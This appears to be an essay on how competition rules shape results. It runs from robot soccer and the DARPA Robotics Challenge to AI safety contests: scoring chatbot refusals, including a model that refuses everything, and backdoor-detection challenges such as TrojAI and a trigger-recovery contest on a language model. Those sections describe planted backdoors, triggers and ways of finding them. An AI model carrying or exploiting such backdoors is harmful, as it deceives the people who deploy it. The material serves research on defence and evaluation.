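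Contests for students produced similar results more quickly. Croxell, Mead and Weinberg (2006), in *Designing Robot Competitions That Promote AI Solutions*, describe a 2003 contest at their university in which robots had to move ping-pong balls to the opponent's side of a sloping arena. The organisers wanted students to use sensors, but the best strategy was to fling balls over the ridge at random and let them roll down the other side. By the final rounds, nearly every team had rebuilt its robot to do that. At a national contest in 2006, the winning team's three robots had only touch sensors. They drove into walls on purpose to find out where they were and straighten up. Croxell and colleagues had entered a robot with sonar and a camera, and noticed that teams like theirs often ran out of time.

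These are anecdotes, some from people who ran a rival event or lost, but there is also a systematic test. In *Performance Competitions as Research Infrastructure*, Kaminka, Frank and colleagues (2003) changed the conditions under which 30 RoboCup teams played. The teams had specialised so heavily that they could not handle even changes that should have helped them. Teams that performed better tended to be less robust. From one year to the next, the teams improved more in performance than in robustness, although RoboCup's organisers had named robustness as a key challenge.

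### Why bad rules last

Organisers usually hear about a bad rule soon after teams start to exploit it. Removing it is harder, partly because in both RoboCup and FIRA the teams have a large say in the rules. A group that has spent three years on a dribbling device will argue for rules that keep it useful. The rescue league had the same problem with teleoperation. Most teams relied on a human operator, so a rule that rewarded autonomy would have helped few of the people discussing it.

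Money is another reason, because a large public event is expensive and an exciting game helps to pay for it. Anderson and colleagues thought the small-size league would probably never ban its kicking and dribbling devices, because teams had invested in them and because they made the games fast. They also say that RoboCup kept the Aibo robot dog long after Sony stopped making it, partly because the public found it cute.

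Their prediction held for many years. In Robohub's *An interview with Nicolai Ommer*, Ommer named dribbling in one-on-one situations as the league's main hardware improvement of recent years. He was a member of TIGERs Mannheim, a 2024 finalist, and sat on one of the committees that run the league.

In July 2025, RoboCup (2025) announced in *Re-Imagining RoboCup* that 2027 would be the last international year for the small-size, middle-size and simulation leagues. The decision came from its trustees, who wanted all soccer to move to humanoids. They presented this as a way to keep up with advances in robots and AI, and did not mention problems with the rules. Still, they were able to close leagues for no longer leading toward the 2050 goal. A league run by its own entrants would hardly have closed itself for that reason.

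The decision had downsides. In RoboCup Small Size League's *Major Updates Regarding the Future of the Small Size League*, the committees wrote that they had learned of the new direction only during that year's event. RoboCup Small Size League's *Small Size League Community Survey Result* later found that 85% of teams planned to continue anyway. The trustees had said teams could play under the RoboCup name at regional events, and the committees planned to pick one such event each year as a world cup.

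Entrants should still have some say in the rules, because they know which tasks are within reach, and Behnke warns that a hopeless challenge attracts nobody. RoCKIn, a European project that ran contests for household and factory robots in 2014 and 2015, is a useful model. Past participants and other roboticists could comment openly on the rules, and a committee made up mostly of senior researchers then issued the final version four or five months before the event (Lima 2017, *The RoCKIn Project*).

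### Testing one robot in many events

Anderson and colleagues responded to specialised machines by testing a broader range of skills. FIRA's HuroCup, a contest for humanoid robots, began in 2002 with five teams and a plan to play soccer. The organisers soon found soccer a poor test of a humanoid. Teams quickly developed a good walk and kick for the flat wooden floor. After that, the main difficulty was working out where the robot and the other players were, which is much the same problem for a robot on wheels.

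They replaced the single game with a set of events, and by 2009 there were eight:

- a sprint of 3 metres forward and then backward
- an obstacle run
- a penalty kick
- lifting and carrying weights over uneven ground
- weight lifting, with compact discs as the weights
- basketball, with a table tennis ball
- a marathon of 42.195 metres on one set of batteries
- a climbing wall with randomly placed holds

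In HuroCup, the same robot has to enter every event without human help, and its scores are added up. A special motor for throwing would help at basketball, but its weight would slow the robot in the sprint and make it harder to balance while lifting. Anderson and colleagues report that teams rarely tried one, and that the robots were still plain humanoids with two legs, two arms and a camera. This is the organisers' own account, and they did not test whether the robots coped better with unfamiliar tasks. The reasoning is still sound, because adding up the scores discourages specialisation without requiring anyone to list every forbidden device.

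HuroCup also found a good way to phase out a device that teams already used, which was to make it less useful before banning it. In 2004 about half the teams used infrared distance sensors in the obstacle run, which then consisted of walls. The organisers wanted robots to rely on more general perception, so they added holes that a robot must not step into and gates that it could crawl through, which infrared sensors cannot easily detect. Fewer teams used the sensors after that, and when HuroCup finally banned them for 2009, few complained because few still relied on them.

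### Vague rules and yearly changes

HuroCup's rules deliberately leave measurements and colours loose, so that no team can build a vision system for lines of one exact width and then demand that the organisers repaint the floor. Croxell and colleagues similarly suggest that organisers of student contests keep the size of the arena secret and place objects at random. They also suggest allowing more time, because a robot that senses its surroundings before acting is slower than one that drives into walls. They had built a search-and-rescue exercise for a class this way, but they report no results showing that better designs won.

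Loose rules can also make results depend more on luck. The carpet in the small-size league is not standardised, and Ommer says that a team needs some luck for its specially built dribbling hardware to work well on the carpet it finds. Organisers can't learn much from one surprise carpet about which team has the more adaptable robot. They would have to run each robot on several carpets and combine the results. RoCKIn came close to this by scoring each team on the average of several runs instead of its best one. But it kept the conditions the same for every run, and Lima concedes that this may not fully test how a robot adapts to the unexpected.

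Rules can also forbid exploitation in general terms. From its first year, RoboCup's simulation league had a clause against unsportsmanlike conduct, which banned anything contrary to the spirit of the competition. The small-size league instead tried to specify everything precisely. In Stone's experience, the general clause can cause heated arguments but is better for research, because teams spend less time looking for gaps in the wording. The clause needs a referee whom the teams trust, and it works less well against a strategy like flinging ping-pong balls, which doesn't violate any sensible idea of fair play.

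RoboCup's main remedy has been to change the rules from year to year. It removed the walls around the field and the coloured markers, and enlarged the fields. Each change brought the game closer to human soccer and made some old shortcut useless. Rule changes also help newcomers. Stone contrasts RoboCup with computer chess, where the rules never changed and the leaders gained such an advantage in specialised hardware that new teams could hardly catch up. He also describes a contest for trading programs that act as travel agents, bidding for flights and hotel rooms. The hotel auctions all closed at the end of the game in the first year but at random times in the second, so returning entrants had a new problem to solve alongside the newcomers.

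Rule changes have clearly made the soccer harder. Judging by the results of Kaminka and colleagues, they have done less to improve adaptability, probably because organisers announce them beforehand. A team with months to prepare for white goals can build a system specifically for them. To test whether a robot can handle change, organisers have to change something the team hasn't prepared for.

Organisers can also stop a hardware race by giving everyone the same robot, as the Aibo league did. RoboCup has been moving that way again, this time through the market. Both sides in the eleven-a-side match used humanoids from one manufacturer, Booster Robotics. In *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (Jiang, 2026), the company says that leading teams no longer have to build a robot from scratch and can concentrate on perception, decisions and teamwork. Booster has a commercial interest in saying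 this, but the claim fits what Behnke saw in the Aibo league, where teams worked on software because they could not alter the hardware. Stone objects that some of the interesting research is in the hardware, and a common robot ends that research.

### Playing beside strangers' robots

In 2014 RoboCup tried a remedy that was much harder to prepare for. A soccer team's robots normally run the same group's software, so they can cooperate by following a shared plan. In the drop-in games, each team contributed one robot, which played in a side of five with robots from four other teams. The organisers announced the line-ups between half an hour and a few hours before play and told teams not to coordinate.

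*Benchmarking Robot Cooperation without Pre-Coordination in the RoboCup Standard Platform League*, by Genter, Laue and Stone, describes the event, which all three helped to organise. Robots from 23 teams played fifteen 20-minute games, with each robot scheduled for six. Half of a robot's score came from the average goal difference of its sides. The other half came from six human judges, who gave points for actions that helped the team, such as passing and good positioning, and deducted points for actions that hurt it. On each measure, the best robot received 100 points and the worst 0, with the others spaced in between.

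The results differed considerably from those of the main tournament, in which teams played with their own robots:

| Team | Place in the main tournament | Place in the drop-in games |
|---|---|---|
| rUNSWift (Australia) | 1 | 9 |
| HTWK (Germany) | 2 | 2 |
| B-Human (Germany) | 3 | 1 |
| UChile (Chile) | 4 | 22 |

Across all the teams that entered both, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.30, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Genter and colleagues conclude that good basic skills and a team's normal software are not enough to play well with unfamiliar teammates. That is probably right, but luck must also have weakened the correlation. Each robot played only six games, and its goal difference depended on four teammates and five opponents as well as its own play.

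The games did produce a kind of cooperation. The organisers combined robots from the five best drop-in teams into one side, which lost 4–2 to rUNSWift, the tournament champion. rUNSWift's closest match in the main tournament had been a 5–1 win in the final.

The new rules also had flaws of their own:

- *Absent robots got credit.* A robot scheduled for a game received the side's goal difference even if it never went onto the field.
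- *One team distorted the judges' scale.* Judges gave −20 points for each half that a robot missed. A Mexican entry missed most of its games and averaged −15.6, far below everyone else. This pushed 17 of the 23 robots above 70 points out of 100, so the judges' opinions had less influence on the final ranking than the organisers wanted.
- *Some teams avoided playing in goal.* They believed that the scoring put goalkeepers at a disadvantage, although a side of five needs one.
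- *Distrust paid off.* Some robots sent false or incomplete messages. Three of the top five teams either discarded most of what their teammates sent or checked how reliable it was. Others stationed their robot at a fixed spot and waited for the ball, which avoided collisions that might cost points.

For 2015 the organisers replaced goal difference with a simple record of win, draw, loss or absent, and gave the judges more weight. They excluded extremely low scores when setting the judges' scale, barred robots that could not send proper messages, and scheduled more but shorter games. A test of teamwork that teams could not rehearse was possible, but the organisers had to revise the rules before the scores measured what they intended.

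### The case for narrow tasks

Although entrants have exploited narrow tasks, Stone argues that repeating one eventually brings out the general abilities that organisers want. The team with the best tricks for the particular game usually wins the first contest. At RoboCup in 1997, the teams with the best basic sensing and movement won in two leagues. A year later several teams had matched those skills, so other differences, such as strategy, mattered more. In the first year of the trading contest, programs differed mainly in how well they solved a puzzle specific to the game, which was how to share out flights, rooms and tickets among clients. In the second year many entrants solved it perfectly with methods that others had published, and the results depended on how well programs anticipated the market.

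This only works if teams publish their methods, since otherwise each one has to rediscover last year's tricks. It also requires the task to stay much the same, which conflicts with the yearly changes that weaken specialised designs. RoboCup merged two humanoid leagues for 2026, and its *Newsletter #1* for the new league says that one set of rules will allow more direct comparison of approaches.

Like Behnke, Stone does not think a win shows which part of a system was better, and he ran separate controlled experiments to test his own methods. RoCKIn included the kind of subsystem test Behnke had asked for. Alongside whole tasks, it scored single abilities, such as grasping an object without first driving to it and finding it.

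Stone's account and the findings of Kaminka and colleagues are compatible. Teams got better at soccer year after year, and general strategy came to matter more, but the ability to cope with altered conditions lagged behind. An organiser can keep a fixed core task to track progress from year to year, and add a smaller part with conditions entrants have not seen. The core task needs to stay the same long enough for methods to spread, and the unseen part has to count towards the score, or teams will ignore it.

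### A rule for scoring refusals

The same problems appear when writing rules for an AI safety competition. Suppose an organiser wants chatbots that refuse harmful requests, and its first draft gives each entry 500 harmful requests and awards a point for every refusal. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to everything would score 500 out of 500 without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the ability the organiser wants to measure.

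The obvious repair is to add 500 harmless requests and award a point for each one the model answers well. Four invented models show what happens:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered well | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | Disqualified |
| Answers everything | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | Third |
| Strict | 495 | 400 | 495 | 895 | First |
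| Lenient | 450 | 475 | 450 | 925 | Second |

Under the second draft, refusing everything earns no more than answering everything, and both lose badly. But the lenient model now beats the strict one, even though it answers 50 harmful requests and the strict model answers only 5. Because the points are added together, one unhelpful reply to an innocent question counts against a model as much as one set of instructions for making a nerve agent. That might be acceptable for minor harms, but not for grave ones.

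The third draft therefore ranks only models that answer at least 80% of the harmless requests well. Among those, the model that answers the fewest harmful requests ranks highest, so the strict model wins. Teams will probably stop improving usefulness once they reach 80%, so the organiser should set the threshold at the level it would accept in a finished product.

The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the formula. If they are all about recipes and holiday plans, a crude filter that refuses any message containing "kill" or "poison" will score very well. It would be relying on a convenience of the test, as did the robots that navigated by yellow goals. The organiser should include innocent requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program or which cleaning products are poisonous to cats, and harmful requests written in mild language. The organiser must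 also check the content of the answers, because a model could otherwise earn its 80% with polite but unhelpful replies.

HuroCup's example suggests varying the tasks too. The organiser could test the same model on single questions, long conversations, document summaries and several languages. It should not add up the results as HuroCup does, though, because an attacker can choose the setting. Suppose one model refuses every harmful request in three settings but only 60% in the fourth, while another refuses 88% in all four. The first has the higher average, at 90%, but an attacker would choose the setting where it complies 40% of the time. Ranking models by their worst setting puts the second one ahead.

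Software contests cannot copy one part of HuroCup's remedy. A motor added for throwing makes a robot heavier in every event, whereas a software team can add a separate filter for each published kind of task with almost no effect on the others. If teams knew every kind of task in advance, they would therefore build a collection of special-purpose filters. To prevent this, the organiser has to keep some kinds of task secret, perhaps role-play or requests buried in code, until the teams have submitted their models.

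## Scoring entries on hidden tests

An organiser has to run the entries itself to keep test material secret, because entrants can study anything they receive. The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, did this on a large scale in its TrojAI programme, the closest counterpart in AI safety to a robotics challenge series. Between 2020 and 2024, teams built programs to detect backdoors in AI models, in rounds that moved from image classifiers to large language models. IARPA paid several research groups to take part and let anyone else enter, but it attracted less outside interest than it had hoped. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the rounds and a set of experiments on the entries.

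In the programme's scenario, a buyer receives a finished model from someone else. For example, an agency might buy software that reads traffic signs. The software passes every ordinary test, but somebody trained it to misread any stop sign with a small coloured shape on it. The agency has the model but not the training data, and it wants to find the problem before anyone uses the software.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

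A typical round had six steps:

1. The US standards agency, NIST, trained a batch of models, about half of them with backdoors, and divided them into training, test and holdout sets. The February 2021 round had 1,007 training models and 288 in each of the other sets.
2. NIST published the training set, so that teams could build detectors using models whose status they knew.
3. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into one sealed file and uploaded it. A short trial on a few public models showed whether it would run.
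4. NIST ran the detector on the hidden test models, on an isolated machine with no internet connection. For each model, the detector had to give a probability that it contained a backdoor.
5. A public web page ranked the teams. A team could submit again after roughly 12 hours.
6. NIST ran detectors on the holdout set as well, to check whether teams had used their repeated submissions to tune them to the test set.

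Teams did not receive the test models, because IARPA wanted detectors that worked automatically, and researchers with access could have inspected each model by hand. Sending the models out would have been simpler, since research software often breaks when its authors aren't there to fix it. For the official ranking, NIST also required that detectors be retrainable on a new set of similar models, so that they would remain usable after the round.

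To make the tests, NIST and its partners produced 27 sets containing 19,264 models in total, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. They set aside another 28,235 models that were surplus or failed the accuracy requirements. Accuracy mattered because a clean model that keeps misreading one sign looks much like a model with a backdoor, and detectors raised false alarms of this kind throughout the programme. The organisers also made the training sets smaller over time, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from. The first round supplied 1,000 models, and some later rounds supplied only one clean model and one backdoored one.

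### Running detectors on other rounds' models

Reese and colleagues tested for over-specialisation by taking detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4, all of them about images of traffic signs, and running each on the models from the other two rounds. Most did worse away from their own round. One team's round 3 entries, for example, did well on round 3 and poorly on both of the others. The team that improved most was Perspecta-PurdueRutgers:

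| Entries built for | On round 2 models | On round 3 models | On round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Good | Weak | Poor |
| Round 3 | Good for several entries | Good | None good |
| Round 4 | Good for some entries | Fair for some entries | Good |

The final report counts this as a success for the programme, and the team's last detectors worked on a wider range of models than its first. But the improvement was on earlier rounds, whose training models the team had already been able to study. The round 3 entries still failed on the unseen models of round 4. A buyer needs a detector that works on backdoors invented after it was built, and the experiment gives little evidence that the teams were getting better at building one.

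The result resembles what Kaminka and colleagues found when they changed the playing conditions for robot soccer teams. Alignment researchers have a similar problem when they train a model on cases that closely resemble the test. The TrojAI evidence covers only three rounds. A detector built for images cannot examine a language model, and when NIST later tried to run old image detectors on a 2022 round, the detectors could not load the newer models because a software library had changed.

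In a second experiment, Reese and colleagues tested for overfitting by comparing detectors' scores on the training, test and holdout sets from round 4 alone. A detector that had memorised its training models would do much better on the training set than on the other two. If a team had used its repeated submissions to work out the test answers, its detector would do better on the test set than on the holdout set.

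Three early entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers scored very well on the training models but badly on both hidden sets, the test set and the holdout set. The team's next entry scored worse on the training models but better on both hidden sets, and the team passed the target for the round. The hidden test thus exposed overfitting to the training data. No team examined did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams apparently did not overfit to the hidden test itself, at least in this round.

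This check could not have detected over-specialisation, because all three sets came from the same batch of models. A detector that relied on some habit of the organisers, such as the way they chose their triggers, would have done equally well on all three.

### Confidence and ranking

In the early rounds, TrojAI ranked detectors by *cross-entropy*. A detector's loss on each model is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. These losses are averaged over all models, and a lower average is better. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor receives a loss of 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it a 99.9% chance receives 6.9.

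The programme later made *ROC-AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, its main measure. The curve plots the share of backdoored models that a detector catches against the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0.5 for guessing.

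The two measures can disagree sharply. Consider a detector that is right 85% of the time, on clean and backdoored models alike, and always states 99% confidence. Its loss is 0.85 × 0.010 for the right answers plus 0.15 × 4.605 for the wrong ones, or about 0.699. A detector that has learned nothing and always answers 50% has a loss of 0.693, which is better. If the first detector gives exactly the same verdicts with less confidence, its loss falls a long way:

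| Detector | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | ROC-AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Right 85% of the time, 99% confident | 0.699 | 0.85 |
| Right 85% of the time, 95% confident | 0.493 | 0.85 |
| Right 85% of the time, 85% confident | 0.423 | 0.85 |
| Always answers 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Teams soon learned to adjust their stated confidence. In round 11, one team cut its loss from 0.35 to 0.26 over about 14 submissions, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In round 12, a team limited its detector to two answers, 0 and 0.92, and got the lowest loss of the round, 0.147. A later entry with more varied answers had a worse loss, 0.244, but the best ROC-AUC of the round, 0.992. Like the robot soccer teams that perfected their kickers, these teams worked on what the score rewarded, but this work did little to help them tell clean models from backdoored ones.

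Cross-entropy is useful because it rewards detectors whose stated confidence matches their accuracy. A buyer deciding whether to put a model into a power station needs to know whether "99%" means one mistake in a hundred or one in seven. ROC-AUC doesn't measure this. A detector that gave every clean model 0.90 and every backdoored model 0.95 would score a perfect 1, but a buyer with one model to check would not know where to set the threshold. ROC-AUC suits an inspector who has many models and time to examine only the most suspicious. The simplest solution is to publish both scores and rank by the one that matches how people will use the detector.

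A buyer also could not tell from either score how often a detector's alarms would be false in practice. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but backdoors are presumably rare outside the competition. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a detector that is right 85% of the time would wrongly flag about 150 of the 999 clean models, so nearly every alarm would be false. To show this, an organiser can also report how many backdoors a detector catches when it may flag only, say, one clean model in 1,000, though measuring that would take thousands of clean models.

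TrojAI also held two rounds for repairing models, in which a tool had to remove a backdoor without damaging the model. The main score was the fraction by which the repair reduced the trigger's success rate, multiplied by the fraction of the model's ordinary accuracy that remained. For example, a repair would score 0.855 (0.9 × 0.95) if it made the trigger work 90% less often and kept 95% of the accuracy. A repair that left the model with no accuracy would score 0, even if it removed the backdoor completely.

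### How much of the subject a test covers

A model's builder chooses many settings, including the model's design, the number of image categories, the type of trigger and how much of the training data to poison. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues calculated that the settings they could control and wanted to study allowed about 900 million different models. They had about 300 to analyse, or one in every three million. Even a simple model took 5 to 10 hours to train on a data-centre chip, so training all 900 million on one chip would take at least half a million years.

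A small sample can give a fairly reliable average if it is chosen well. Pollsters question about a thousand people to learn about millions. If NIST had drawn its 300 models at random from all 900 million, a detector that was right on 85% of them would probably be right on between 81% and 89% of the rest.

But testing on 300 models reveals little about particular combinations. Even six settings with three options each give 729 combinations, so at least 429 would have no model in the test. A detector could fail on all of those without losing a point. As with the chatbots' refusals, the average also hides the weakness an attacker would exploit.

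The average also depends on which models the organiser includes. In the September 2022 image round, the better detectors were right about 87% of the time on models that sorted images into more than 15 categories, and about 76% on models with fewer. They also did much worse on backdoored models whose triggers were all small shapes than on those with a filter that changed the colours of the whole image. If NIST had included more filters, the same detectors would have scored higher. An organiser should therefore publish results separately for each kind of model and trigger, with the number of models behind each figure.

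### From images to language models

Two approaches dominated the programme. *Weight analysis* looks for unusual statistics in a model's internal numbers without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the detector has clean and backdoored examples to compare. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew.

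The general ideas carried over from one domain to another, but a detection method that worked for images often failed for language, and teams had to do substantial work each time the programme moved to a new domain. This is partly because a search can adjust a pixel's colour slightly and see whether the model's output moves in the right direction, whereas text is made of separate words, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "bridge". A sponsor that hopes a contest on image models will protect language models should therefore expect to pay for much of the work again.

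Results on large language models varied widely. In a round that opened in April 2024, the triggers and responses were fixed strings of text, and four teams' detectors achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1. In the last detection round for language models, that October, no detector reached 0.6. The final report calls these models an unsolved "security crisis". It argues that there are too many possible inputs to search, and that an attacker can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

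The October scores show that the programme ended without a dependable detector for language models. They don't establish the broader claim that traditional methods are obsolete, because TrojAI held only two detection rounds on large language models and tested no model above 9 billion parameters. But weight analysis had already become less effective as models grew, so there is little reason to expect better results on the much larger models companies now sell.

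### Contests that hide only the answers

Two other backdoor contests gave entrants the models under test and hid only the triggers:

| | TrojAI detection rounds | Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 | European Space Agency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants received | Training models | The model under test and some of its triggers | All 45 models under test and a clean one |
| Organiser kept secret | The test and holdout models | The remaining triggers | The trigger in each model |
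| Entrants submitted | A working detector | Proposed triggers | 45 reconstructed triggers |

This arrangement takes less work for the organiser, who only has to compare files. It also lets the organiser ask what triggers a backdoor, which is a harder question than whether one exists.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants received all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Half of the score measured how closely the wording of the proposed triggers matched that of the planted ones. The other half measured whether the proposed triggers, planted or not, made the model produce the harmful output.

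The winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for making the model produce the outputs, and 0.167 for recovering the planted triggers. Submitting random sentences similar to the example triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for recovery because of accidental overlaps in wording. The team could therefore make the model misbehave almost at will, but had learned essentially nothing about the planted triggers. Its combined score of 0.577 does not show this difference.

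Which half matters depends on what the defender wants to know. Any trigger that works is a weakness, so a company that wants to fix its model should care about all of them. But finding one does not show that somebody tampered with the model. Maloyan and colleagues report that a search could often easily find more effective triggers close to the planted ones. TrojAI had the same difficulty when clean models learned bad shortcuts from their training data and detectors mistook these for backdoors.

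The entrants also had more help than a real defender would, because they knew the exact harmful outputs and some of the triggers. One team found a trigger for one output much faster when it started its search from a known trigger for another, even when the two had nothing visibly in common. That could be a clue to how backdoors work, but it could equally be a side effect of planting 1,000 of them in the same model, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

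In the European Space Agency's contest, entrants did recover planted triggers. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 217 teams took part between May and August 2025, for prizes totalling $1,000. The models forecast spacecraft readings, and each backdoored model had learned to repeat a particular pattern in its forecast when that pattern appeared in recent readings. This could lead mission controllers to expect an event that was not coming. Teams had to reconstruct the patterns.

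The score was the average gap between the submitted pattern and the true one, as a fraction of the true pattern's range. Submitting all zeros gave an error of 0.173, and only half of the teams did better. The winner's error was 0.044, and most of its reconstructions looked very close to the originals.

This was possible partly because the backdoor repeated its own trigger. A team could feed the model a guess, check whether the same shape came back, and use the output as its next guess. In the language-model challenge, the harmful output contained no such clue about the words that set it off. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The challenge used one type of attack, every trigger had the same length, which entrants knew, and most of the shapes were simple. The winner explicitly assumed that a person had designed them, and began its search with 35 likely shapes such as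 steps and square waves. The organisers had included one random, jagged pattern to catch methods that depended on guessing, and the winner reconstructed that one accurately too.

The organizers protected the ranking differently from TrojAI. During the contest, teams saw scores based on 15 of the 45 triggers, without knowing which 15, and the final ranking used the other 30. Each team could submit three times a day and choose at most two entries for the final ranking. Adjusting answers to raise the public score would not help a team on the other 30 triggers unless the changes also improved its method.

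One of the 45 models had no backdoor, so the right answer was zeros. This model puzzled many teams. The second-placed team noticed that its program never settled on an answer for the model, and entered the zeros by hand. The rules allowed this, and a human analyst might sensibly do the same, but the team's score on that model reflects the team's judgement rather than its software. TrojAI's sealed detectors prevented teams from entering answers by hand. A single decoy is also too few to measure how often a method raises a false alarm.

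### What secrecy protects

A team with a detector that doesn't work can still get a high score in four main ways: memorising the answers, solving the test by hand, reporting only its best run, or working out the answers by trial and error. The organiser can prevent the first three by running the entries itself on hidden models, and can make the fourth unlikely to succeed by also limiting submissions and keeping a holdout set.

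Hidden test models can still differ from the ones a detector will meet later. For TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on the rejected models. The results varied greatly, and the worst was close to guessing. With only 12 models in this test, the exact figures mean little, but attackers have no reason to meet NIST's standard, because a trigger that works half the time is good enough for someone who can try it repeatedly. In an earlier question-answering round, detectors lost much less on unreliable triggers, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of under 0.05, so an organiser cannot tell in advance which changes will matter.

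The remedy is to score entries on a second hidden set of models, which differ from the training models in ways the entrants don't know about, and to publish that score separately. This set might contain less reliable triggers, new kinds of trigger, or backdoors planted by a separate group using its own methods. It need not cost much, since NIST ran its experiment on models it had already trained and discarded.

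Even a varied hidden set contains only backdoors that someone made before seeing the detectors. An organiser can address this by giving the best detectors from one round to a group of attackers, then testing the next round's entries on the backdoors those attackers make. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge partly did this, with one competition for planting backdoors and another for detecting them.

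## Staging the event and reading a single result

An organiser can run a sealed backdoor detector on hundreds of hidden models and repeat the whole test the next day. Live events seldom allow this much testing. A robot gets one or two attempts in front of a crowd, and its ranking depends on them. The DARPA Robotics Challenge is a good case to study because its teams later explained in unusual detail what had gone wrong.

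### The disaster course

The scenario came from the 2011 meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Before the first event, NIST said its researchers had taken eight basic tasks from the response to the accident and turned them into standard tests.

At the trials in Florida in December 2013, teams attempted the tasks one at a time. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* reports that robots had up to 30 minutes for each task and that most used at least half that time. The robots drew power through a cord, and a safety line caught them if they fell. A Japanese team, Schaft, won.

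For the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, DARPA removed the safety lines and gave each robot one hour to do eight tasks in a row:

1. drive a small utility vehicle along a simple course
2. get out of it
3. open a door and go through
4. turn a valve through a full circle
5. pick up a power tool and cut a hole in a wall
6. do a surprise task, which was pulling a lever on the first day and moving a plug to another socket on the second
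7. cross either a field of cinder blocks or a patch of light debris
8. climb four stairs

Each task was worth one point, and time broke ties. If a robot fell, people could lift it back up, with a ten-minute penalty. Each of the 24 robots could run once a day for two days, and its better run counted. First prize was $2 million.

DARPA also limited what the operators could see from their garage on the far side of the fairgrounds. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (2015) explains that once a robot had opened the door, its steady data link carried only 9,600 bits per second. A one-second burst of fast data arrived about every 30 seconds. A one-megabyte photograph would take about 14 minutes over the steady link, so nobody could guide a robot's arm by watching live video. Operators had to study the last burst, give an instruction, and wait to see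 what happened.

### Dividing the work between person and robot

Every team used remote operators, but they used them differently. MIT Technology Review described the approach of several leading teams, listed here in order of finish:

| Team | Points | How the team divided the work |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST (South Korea) | 8 | Balanced the operators' decisions against the robot's own recognition of its surroundings |
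| IHMC (Florida) | 8 | Let the operator take over more when the robot was stuck or a simulation predicted trouble |
| Carnegie Mellon | 8 | Used a similar sliding scale |
| NimbRo (University of Bonn) | 7 | Controlled the robot more directly, with nine people handling different tasks |
| MIT | 7 | Pointed to an area that might hold a lever and let the robot plan the rest |

Gill Pratt, who ran the challenge for DARPA, said the robots were "mostly just puppets". Atkeson, Babu and colleagues found in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that no robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous, even within one task. Typically, the operator marked an object, such as the valve, in an image. The robot's software then worked out the object's exact position and size, planned the movement and kept the robot balanced. The software usually had only one plan for each task, because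 teams knew in advance what sort of valve, door handle and vehicle to expect.

Teams often automated the tasks that operators did badly. On Atkeson's team, an operator in the garage steered the car remotely, which worked even when the picture was delayed. But operators found it hard to control speed by telling the robot to press the pedal, so the robot held the speed itself.

Spectators could hardly tell when a robot was acting alone, and the scores didn't show it either. NimbRo and MIT both earned seven points, though MIT's robot planned much more of its own movement. Someone choosing a robot for a site with no data link would learn little from the ranking.

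### What the teams reported

Atkeson and colleagues competed as WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon. After the finals, they invited the other teams to explain what had caused their falls, failed tasks, long pauses and operator errors. They combined the replies with what they had seen at the event and on video.

They wanted to test two explanations in particular. One was that CHIMP, Carnegie Mellon's other robot, fell because its operators were trying to go fast. Its designers had built it to stand without balancing, so the fall was a surprise. The other explanation, from the Japanese press, was that Japan's robots did badly because they lacked autonomy.

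Atkeson and colleagues found no robot that fell because it moved too fast. But hurrying did affect the operators. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. The researchers also found that teams used autonomy in much the same way, which gives the Japanese explanation little support, although they don't report separate results for the Japanese teams.

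The replies also described other causes:

- *Small changes in conditions.* KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell.
- *Software bugs.* Three teams had bugs that they had missed in extensive testing, including tests on copies of the course. One bug helped to cause a fall on the stairs.
- *Unreliable hardware.* WPI-CMU's robot ran for hours, or at most days, between breakdowns, and both its forearms rarely worked at once. The team had nevertheless planned to use both hands for the drill.
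- *DARPA's own equipment.* WPI-CMU lost its data link for at least six minutes while the clock ran. CHIMP lost its link while driving, when it should have had a full connection, and crashed the car.

The public mostly saw the robots falling. A compilation of falls by the magazine IEEE Spectrum drew 1.4 million views in its first month, and DARPA's own drew 140,000. The lesson people took was that robots are slow and fall down, which Atkeson and colleagues called superficial because it left out the reasons. Their team entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem and left believing that better controls for the operators would be the cheapest improvement.

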